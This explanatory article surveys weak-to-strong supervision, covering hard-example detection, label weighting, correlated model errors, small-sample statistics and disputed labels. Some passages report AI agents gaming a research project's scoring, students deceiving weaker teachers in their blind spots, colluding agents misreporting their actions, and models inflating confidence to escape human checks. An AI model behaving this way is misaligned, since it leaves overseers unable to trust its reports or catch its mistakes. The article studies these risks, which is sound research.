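Shin and colleagues used similarity to look for overlapping examples, which have both an easy clue and a hard one. Their program first treats the examples with the lowest teacher confidence as hard-only. It then takes the dot product of every other example's embedding with that of each hard-only example. An example's overlap score is the largest absolute value among its dot products.

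Suppose an embedding had two numbers, the first for easy clues and the second for hard ones. A hard-only example might be (0, 2), an overlapping one (3, 2) and an easy-only one (3, 0). The overlapping example's dot product with the hard-only one is 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4, and the easy-only example's is 0, so the program can tell them apart. Real embeddings don't separate clues so neatly, and Shin and colleagues' guarantee gets weaker as the noise and the number of dimensions grow. Examples that the teacher gets wrong with confidence also never enter the hard-only group.

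On real datasets, students could do worse than their teachers where overlapping examples were scarce or the program detected them poorly.

Shin and colleagues also use the scores to choose between data sources. The program samples from every source, then takes more from those that seem to have the most overlap, while still occasionally trying the others. In a simulation with five sources, it increasingly sampled from the one where 80% of examples overlapped, and so needed less data than random sampling. It could also beat random sampling on real datasets. But Shin and colleagues created the two sources in that test with the same detection program, so the result doesn't show that the program can detect overlap in data from elsewhere.

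### Automated research on weak labels

The largest recent search for ways to use such signals is the April 2026 project by Wen and colleagues. It used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student on three yes/no tasks: choosing the better of two chat replies, checking solutions to mathematics problems, and checking computer programs. Some test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, and the rest came from different or harder ones.

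Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat task. The methods were training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing out the student's own judgement without labels, and training the student to write criticism that helps the teacher. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the chat task in parallel, each starting from a different, loosely described idea. They could run experiments, share findings with each other and submit predictions for scoring. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000. When the agents were not given starting ideas, they soon settled on similar methods, and Anthropic reports a PGR of almost three times the human baseline. Some agents gamed the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified the entries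 in which it found this.

The agents never saw the true labels, but every score they received was calculated from those labels, so a developer without them could use the finished methods but couldn't repeat the search. The agents could also submit as often as they liked. The winning method was therefore selected partly for its score on the test questions, and 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

Three of the agents' methods are different ways to decide how much each weak label should count.

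**Confident examples first, then all of them (PGR 0.68).** The student trains twice on the half of the examples on which the teacher is most confident, then three times on the whole set with training steps half as large. If a full-sized pass counts as 1, the confident examples get a total weight of 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 and the doubtful ones get 1.5. The hard examples therefore stay in the training set, which avoids the problem that Shi and colleagues found with strict filters, but the student trains on them only after it has partly learned the task.

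**Overlap density selection (PGR 0.75).** This method gives every example four scores and keeps the half with the highest weighted total. The first score measures how well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the weak label from the student's embedding. The second is the share of neighbours with the same label, and the third is how close those neighbours are. The fourth favours examples on which the teacher is moderately sure, and peaks at about 89% confidence. The reasoning is that a nearly certain teacher may be using a shortcut, while a very unsure one is mostly guessing. Despite its name, the method doesn't search for hard clues the way Shin and colleagues do.

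**Posterior label correction (PGR 0.78).** Here the program changes the labels instead of selecting among them. Before any training, it asks the student which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and turns the answers into a starting probability. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, and combines the two by Bayes' rule:

P(A is better | teacher says A) = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

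where p is the student's starting probability that reply A is better, t is how often the teacher says A when A really is better, and f is how often it says A when B is better.

Suppose the student gives A a probability of 20% and the teacher's label is A. If t is 80% and f is 30%, the new label gives A a probability of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 40%, so B is still more likely. On an example where the teacher is close to guessing, with t at 55% and f at 50%, the new label gives A about 22%, close to the student's original 20%. The student trains on these labels, and the program uses the student's improved predictions to correct them a second and final time.

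The program estimates t and f without true answers, by searching for the values that best explain the teacher's labels given the student's starting probabilities. If the student and teacher make the same mistake, the program counts their agreement as evidence that the teacher is reliable.

A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It searched the student's internal activations for a direction that seemed to separate better replies from worse ones, and sharply reduced the weight of labels that disagreed with this direction. It also averaged 16 trained copies of the student, so the result can't be attributed to the reweighting alone.

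### The same methods on other tasks and models

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, adjusting only their settings. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. This second method relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, and that judgement was much poorer on code.

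They also tried posterior label correction on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which chat replies are more helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls the method tested here the agents' most effective, but the research post identifies it as the one that had scored 0.78.

Wen and colleagues think the method failed because Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak. When they asked it to choose between two replies with a single letter, its probabilities for A and B were too close together to correct many labels. Under the formula, a student with no clear preference corrects almost no labels, however capable it is. With p at 50% and the same teacher as before, the label comes out at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 73%, so the teacher's choice stands. The student would have to give A a probability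 below about 27% to overturn it.

They suspect that the way they asked the model caused the poor result, and they hadn't yet tried letting it reason before choosing. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the result comes from one method on one dataset. The result on code suggests the same weakness, though, because the method again depended on a student that could judge the examples before training. Developers most need help with tasks where they can't tell whether the student has that ability.

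### Why agreement can hide mistakes

The remaining signal is disagreement among several labellers, measured as the share who don't choose the most common answer. It is easy to compute, but it works well only if the labellers make different mistakes.

Suppose three labellers are each wrong on 20% of yes/no questions, and their mistakes are independent. All three agree on 52% of the questions, and only 1.5% of those shared answers are wrong. Now suppose they share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 10% of the questions, and they make the rest of their mistakes independently. Each is still wrong 20% of the time, but nearly 14% of the answers they agree on are wrong. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of an easy example would put all of these wrong answers into the training set.

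Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they had both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated labellers would agree more often than chance. But models from the same company agreed more than others did, and accurate models agreed more than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies.

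The same problem appears in other settings. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

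The Colombian result is less discouraging for finding hard examples than for answering them. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model gave the correct answer about nine times in ten. A developer who sent an expert every question on which the models disagreed would catch most of the majority's errors, but the expert might also have to check many questions that the majority had got right.

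### Measuring how alike two models are

Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure is called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

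κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would achieve. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a and b, and every question has n options, it is

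a × b + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (n − 1)

For two models that each average 80% on questions with four options, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.74, κ is about 0.25. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more often than unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1. A developer can measure observed agreement without ground truth, but would need at least a small sample of correct labels to estimate the accuracies a and b.

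Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure the similarity between students and teachers in 12 pairs across 15 language tasks. Students improved most on tasks where they were least like their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects how far the student started behind its teacher. After allowing for that, the correlation was −0.35, which is statistically significant but modest, and it doesn't prove that the difference between the models caused the gain.

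They also compared the trained student's answers with those of its teacher and of a copy of the student trained on ground truth. Where the teacher was wrong and the ground-truth copy was right, the student got 71.9% of the questions right, so it corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on questions it had the knowledge to answer. Where the teacher was right and the ground-truth copy was wrong, the student got 42.2% right. The weak labels therefore brought out knowledge the student already had and also gave it some new knowledge. A developer who discards every label the student disputes would lose some of that new knowledge.

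Among 130 models from a public leaderboard, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. If models' mistakes keep getting more similar as the models improve, disagreement between them will become a weaker sign that an example is hard, and adding more models to the ensemble will help less.

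A developer can still measure how many mistakes the signals miss by having experts label a random sample of the examples that every signal marks as easy. If the weak labels are wrong on 14% of these examples, as with the three labellers, a sample of 50 will contain about seven mistakes. If only 2% are wrong, there is a 36% chance that the sample will contain none. The archive would not discover that its volunteers misdate typed letters unless its sample happened to include a few from before 1900.

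## What goes wrong when supervision rests on a few hard examples

A developer can use a small set of expert labels on hard examples to train the student, decide when to stop training, or estimate how good the student is. All three uses depend on the same few dozen examples, so any flaw in the set affects them all.

### How little fifty labels can show

Suppose an expert checks 50 of a student's answers to hard questions and finds that about 75% are right. The usual 95% interval for a proportion is

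p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured accuracy and n the number of labels. Here it comes to 75% plus or minus 12 points, so the student's true accuracy could easily be 65% or 85%. Halving the margin to 6 points takes four times as many labels.

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many independent results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that tests of language models often have too few questions for it. If all 50 answers are right, p(1 − p) is 0 and so is the margin, as if the student could never make a mistake. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely runs from about 93% to 100%. The paper found that intervals of this kind are much more reliable on small tests.

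The formula also assumes that the 50 results are independent. If the expert answers five questions about each of ten contracts, a student that misreads one contract may get all five questions about it wrong. With m questions in each group and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, n labels give as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 50 labels are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and the margin grows from 12 points to 21.

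Using a small set of expert-labelled examples to choose between students makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose ten versions of a student are all 75% accurate, and an expert tests each on a different 50 questions. The best will score about 84% on average, by luck. If all ten answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. The same happens when a developer uses expert labels to choose a stopping point or a confidence threshold. The remedy is to keep some labels for a final test and use them only once.

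### When most of the sample is hard

Choosing hard examples on purpose makes the sample unlike the data it came from. Suppose a weather service uses a model to name the type of cloud in 10,000 photographs. The model is right on 60% of the 2,000 hard photographs and 95% of the 8,000 easy ones, or 88% overall. The service doesn't know these figures, so it asks a meteorologist to label 80 hard photographs and 20 easy ones. The model is right on 48 of the hard ones and 19 of the easy ones, so its measured accuracy is 67%, 21 points too low.

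The service can correct this by weighting each photograph by the inverse of its chance of selection. A hard photograph had a chance of 80 in 2,000, so each one in the sample stands for 25. An easy photograph had a chance of 20 in 8,000, so each stands for 400. The corrected estimate is

(48 × 25 + 19 × 400) / 10,000 = 0.88

This correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 20 easy photographs. One more mistake on an easy photograph would lower the estimate by four points, compared with a quarter of a point on a hard one. The table shows the 95% margins, in percentage points, for different ways of dividing the 100 labels. The margins are approximate, especially in the last row, which has only five easy photographs.

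| Hard photographs among the 100 | Margin for overall accuracy | Margin for accuracy on hard photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±5.7 | ±21.5 |
| 36 | ±5.3 | ±16.0 |
| 80 | ±7.9 | ±10.7 |
| 95 | ±15.4 | ±9.9 |

Labelling a few extra hard photographs improves the overall estimate, because the model's results vary more on them. The best number for the overall estimate here is 36; beyond that, it gets worse while the estimate for hard photographs keeps improving. The right split between hard and other photographs depends on which estimate the service needs.

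Weighting actively chosen examples goes back at least to *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008), which used weights to correct the bias in training and controlled their variance. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction works because the program selects examples at random with known probabilities. Ordinary uncertainty sampling takes only the top-ranked examples, so the others have no chance of selection, and no weight can make up for their absence. To estimate overall accuracy, a developer has to give every example at least a small chance of selection.

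Weighting is more clearly useful for measuring a model than for training it. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that corrective weights usually give better estimates of error, but that leaving the bias uncorrected can help when a neural network trains on little data. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) also reports results consistent with earlier doubts about such weights in deep learning. A developer can reasonably train on a skewed sample without weights and apply them only when measuring error.

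A model trained on a skewed sample can improve by one measure and get worse by another. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared uncertainty sampling with random selection on three small tables of data. One held telescope readings that a classifier had to sort into gamma rays and background events. With 120 correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised the average of the classifier's accuracies on the two classes by 1.1 points. But when the classifier could mistake at most 5% of background events for gamma rays, the share of gamma rays it caught was 8.3 points lower than with random selection.

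Uncertainty can also be a poor guide to what a model needs to learn for unfamiliar cases. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) tested models that predict the formation energy of chemical compounds. Choosing the training examples the models were most uncertain about often did no better than choosing at random. On compounds containing fluorine, which were very unlike the training data, none of the study's uncertainty estimates beat random selection.

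### Examples a model cannot learn

Some hard examples teach a model almost nothing, even with perfect labels. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) showed in *Mind Your Outliers!* how much this can matter in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. They tested eight methods of choosing which examples to label. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than random selection, and some did worse.

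To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the labels and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question. For 25–30% of the examples, confidence stayed low throughout training. They looked at 100 of these examples from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into a few groups. In one dataset, the questions required outside knowledge or reading text in the picture. In the other, they required several steps of reasoning or had more than one right answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

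Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers. A model's predictions on them are uncertain, so uncertainty sampling selects them for labelling. Training on the labels doesn't help, so the predictions stay uncertain and the method keeps selecting similar examples. Random selection picks such examples only as often as they occur in the data.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly collective outliers, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the problem, but the method isn't practical because it requires the correct answer to every example in the pool. The groups of outliers they found are also specific to the models of 2021. Many current models can read text in a picture, so questions that require this might now be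 worth labelling.

A related problem affects language models that learn from preferences. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one without a separate reward model. To rank pairs of replies by difficulty, they trained models on half of the data and measured the models' loss on the other half. A pair was difficult if models trained on other pairs still tended to favour the rejected reply.

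Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs than when trained on all of them. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little difference, so the gain came from leaving out the difficult ones. Larger models could use more of the data, with the best share rising from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

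The DPO loss suggests why difficult pairs can harm the model. DPO changes the model's weights more for a pair the model ranks wrongly than for one it already ranks correctly, so pairs beyond the model's ability can have a large effect on training without teaching it anything useful. In the reinforcement learning described earlier, by contrast, a problem the model never solves produces no training signal.

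Oh and colleagues found that random selection was hard to beat in preference training, but that choosing by uncertainty helped protect a small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs. With one of the judges, random selection lowered the model's accuracy on standard tests by 9.6 points on average, with huge differences between runs, while uncertainty-based selection left it almost unchanged. Stronger models gained much less from this protection, and each round of uncertainty-based selection took about 20 times as long. The method also looked for requests on which the model was unsure but then chose the pairs of replies between which the model had the clearest preference, so it wasn't a pure test of hard examples.

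A developer can guard against unlearnable examples by sorting the hard ones into kinds and buying a few labels for each kind before buying more. If training on those labels doesn't improve accuracy on other examples of the same kind, the money is better spent elsewhere. With so few labels, though, only a large improvement would be detectable.

### When the expert labels are wrong

Experts are also more likely to make mistakes on hard examples. Uncertainty sampling might therefore collect more wrong labels than random selection does, and those labels could do more damage because the examples lie close to the boundary between the classes.

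Uy tested the two effects separately by adding artificial errors to the labels. In one version, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, the average error rate was the same, but examples near the boundary were more likely to be mislabelled. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling had beaten random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 points, averaged over budgets of 20 to 120 labels.

On breast cancer data, errors concentrated on hard examples reduced uncertainty sampling's advantage over random selection by about a point more than scattered errors did, at most of the error rates Uy tried. On the telescope data and a set of banknote measurements, concentrating the errors made no clear difference. Uncertainty sampling never did worse than random selection on average, even with 30% of labels expected to be wrong. When Uy compared sets with about the same number of wrong labels, errors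 near the boundary did not do significantly more harm than scattered ones, and on the telescope data they did less harm at two of the error rates.

These results suggest that the number of wrong labels matters more than where they are, but the experiment did not test the most dangerous case, in which an expert applies a mistaken rule and mislabels nearly every example of one kind. No example had more than a 45% chance of a wrong label, and the errors were independent, so correct labels should outnumber wrong ones in any large group of similar examples. The first 20 labels were also always correct, and the classifiers were far simpler than language models.

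Gu and colleagues found that label errors reduced performance more as one class became rarer, both with tissue images and with photographs of cats and dogs. This is probably because a rare class has few examples to start with. If only five of 50 expert labels should read "dangerous" and the expert misses two, the student loses 40% of its examples of danger, even though 96% of the labels are correct. Gu and colleagues also found that pretraining makes models more robust to label errors, which should help large language models.

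In preference data, it is difficult to tell whether hard examples do harm because they are hard or because their labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. The student's performance still fell, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But the test can only rule out that most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would make 70% wrong, so training would still go badly even if the original errors had caused the harm. The fall was also larger on a dataset known to contain mislabelled pairs than on a cleaner one.

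Whatever the cause, leaving out the difficult pairs raised the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, by 9–16% over ordinary DPO. That figure may be a little high, because Gao and colleagues chose how many pairs to drop after seeing results on the same test's prompts.

Having several experts label each example can reduce errors in the labels. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But 60 labels then cover 20 examples instead of 60, which makes the small-sample problem worse. Experts who learned from the same textbook may also share its mistakes, in which case the extra labels add little accuracy.

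### Disputes that a majority vote hides

Labellers can also disagree when none of them has made a mistake. Suppose a newspaper asks ten people whether its moderators should remove a joke about a politician who has just died. Six say yes because it would hurt the family, and four say no because it's acceptable to mock politicians. All ten understand the joke and the facts, but they have different values. If the newspaper asks instead whether a comment reveals somebody's home address, a six-to-four split means some have misread the comment or don't know the area.

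More evidence should settle the question about the address but not the one about the joke. A developer can therefore give labellers more time and information and see whether they start to agree. Asking the same people again a week later helps too. A labeller who changes their answer was probably careless or unsure, while labellers who stick to opposing answers and can explain why probably have a real dispute.

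A majority vote records both questions the same way. The joke gets the label "remove", and nothing in the training set shows that four people objected. If the same six labellers outvote the same four on a hundred such questions, the student learns the majority's view on all of them.

Even careful researchers lose this information when they need a single right answer. In the fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues let raters mark a sentence as "Disputed" or "Unsupported", but counted both labels, as well as tied votes, as "Inaccurate" when they calculated accuracy. This is reasonable for scoring fact-checking, but a student trained on such labels could not learn to tell a false claim from one on which good sources conflict.

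Selecting hard examples makes this problem worse, because disagreement over values can be mistaken for difficulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions depend on values, and the developer sends an expert the 100 questions on which labellers disagree most. Those 100 could include all 50 values questions, so expertise couldn't settle half of the expert's set. The student would then learn one expert's opinions on those questions as if they were facts.

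The developer can avoid this by keeping every labeller's answer instead of only the most common one. If the label for the joke is 0.6 instead of 1, cross-entropy is lowest when the student gives "remove" a probability of 60%, so training preserves the split. The split still only describes what the labellers think. Someone has to decide the newspaper's policy on such jokes, and it is better to set that policy in a written rule that people can read and challenge than through an expert's labels.

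### Students that go wrong where the teacher can't judge

A student's mistakes are most dangerous when its teacher can't notice them. Suppose an editor can read French but not Finnish, and her translator is under pressure to work faster. If the translator cuts corners only in Finnish, the editor will think all the work is good.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for this pattern in weak-to-strong training and called it weak-to-strong deception. A weak teacher taught a stronger student to choose the harmless reply from a pair, while the student also had a second, conflicting goal. The models were from the GPT-2 and OPT families, and later experiments included Mistral-7B and Llama 3.

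1. Yang and colleagues trained one student only on the teacher's labels for harmlessness.
2. They trained another student on the same labels plus a competing goal. In one version, the loss rewarded the student for leaning further towards a harmful reply whenever it already preferred that reply. In the other, the student also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful replies.
3. They found the test questions that the first student got right and the second got wrong. These are the cost of the competing goal.
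4. They sorted those questions by what each model knew. A model "knew" a question if, after training on ground truth, it gave the harmless reply a probability of at least 75%.

The deception score is the share of lost questions that the strong model could answer and the weak model couldn't. If the competing goal makes the student lose 200 questions and 60 are of this kind, the score is 0.3.

In reward modelling, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. The scores rose as the student got stronger or the teacher got weaker. The pattern was similar when the students were trained directly on the teacher's preferences, with labels that showed only which reply the teacher had picked.

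The score measures where mistakes fall, not whether the student meant to deceive. If 30% of test questions are ones that only the strong model can answer, and mistakes fall at random, the score will be about 0.3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there are more such questions when the student is stronger, which by itself raises the score. They found that the score grew faster than the share of these questions, and concluded that stronger students are more prone to deceive.

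A simpler explanation doesn't require the student to know anything about its teacher. When the teacher is unsure, its label in the reward modelling experiments is close to 50%, and where it only picks one reply, it picks the wrong one more often. In both cases the labels train the student only weakly towards harmlessness, so the student is more likely to follow the competing goal on those examples. The translator in the example may likewise cut corners in Finnish only because nobody corrects her Finnish.

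This could also explain why one of the remedies failed. Yang and colleagues trained students only on examples that the teacher had labelled correctly and with high confidence, and the deception scores didn't improve. This filter removes the examples that the teacher labelled with low confidence, so the student gets no training against the competing goal on questions of that kind. If so, a developer who trains only on easy examples should be especially careful about competing goals. Bootstrapping with an intermediate model between teacher and student did lower the scores, probably because the intermediate model could answer some questions that the teacher couldn't, but much of the problem remained.

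The student can do damage whether its mistakes come from weak labels or from tracking what its teacher can check, since a harmful mistake that the teacher can't recognise is just as hard to catch if nobody planned it. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is weak labels, a few good labels where the teacher is unsure should help. A student that was tracking what its teacher could check might behave well on those examples and badly elsewhere.

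### What later work found

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured a narrower quantity they call blind-spot deception, the share of the student's mistakes in which the student is confidently wrong while the teacher is unsure. The student is confidently wrong when it scores the better reply below 0.25, and the teacher is unsure when it scores that reply between 0.25 and 0.75. They trained Llama models on two collections of human preferences. Teachers and students learned either by imitating the preferred replies or by reinforcement learning. The table gives the results in per cent.

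| Teacher's training → student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation → imitation | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Imitation → reinforcement learning | 1.9 | 16.2 |
| Reinforcement learning → imitation | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning → reinforcement learning | 45.7 | 7.3 |

In all four comparisons with the same teacher and data, the student trained by reinforcement learning had a higher figure than the student trained by imitation. For students trained by reinforcement learning, the teacher trained by imitation led to the lower figure on PKU-SafeRLHF but the higher one on HH-RLHF. For students trained by imitation, that teacher led to the lower figure on both datasets, though the differences were small.

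Osooli and colleagues suggest that a wide spread in the student's confidence scores could be an early warning sign of blind-spot deception. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 across the eight settings, or 0.89 without the most extreme one. Part of this link comes from how blind-spot deception is defined. In the setting with the least deception, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so if they centre on 0.5, a score below 0.25 is more than two standard deviations away. Such a student can rarely count as confidently wrong, however many mistakes it makes. Osooli and colleagues treat the result as exploratory and haven't tested whether reducing the spread reduces the deception.

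*When Agents Collude* (2026) examines whether a weak supervisor can make a stronger model more honest. It trains a weaker model for honesty, then uses it to supervise the stronger model's own outputs. The tests put models under pressure to take harmful actions, alone or in groups, and check whether they report their actions truthfully and whether any deception continues under follow-up questions. This tests deception more directly than counting wrong answers to preference questions, because a model's false report about its own action is harder to attribute to a weak label.

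### A model that helps choose what people check

Confidence-based routing uses a model's own confidence to select which of its answers people check, so the model has some influence over its own supervision. The fact-checking study used a threshold of 0.62, so people checked a sentence if 20 of the AI's 33 attempts agreed, but not if 21 did. A single attempt could therefore determine whether people had any chance of catching a mistake.

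Jain and colleagues found that the AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and nothing in their results suggests that it was avoiding checks. But training could produce that behaviour without the model planning it. If a developer rewards a model for every answer that stands and penalises it when a person overrules one, reinforcement learning will favour high confidence whether or not the answer is right, because high-confidence answers never reach a person and so always stand. People will then see fewer and fewer of the model's real mistakes.

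Having experts check a random sample of the confident answers would limit this influence, because the model can't affect which answers are sampled. It would also reveal mistakes that the usual signals miss. Every answer would then have a known chance of being checked, so the developer could estimate overall accuracy by weighting the checked answers according to that chance.
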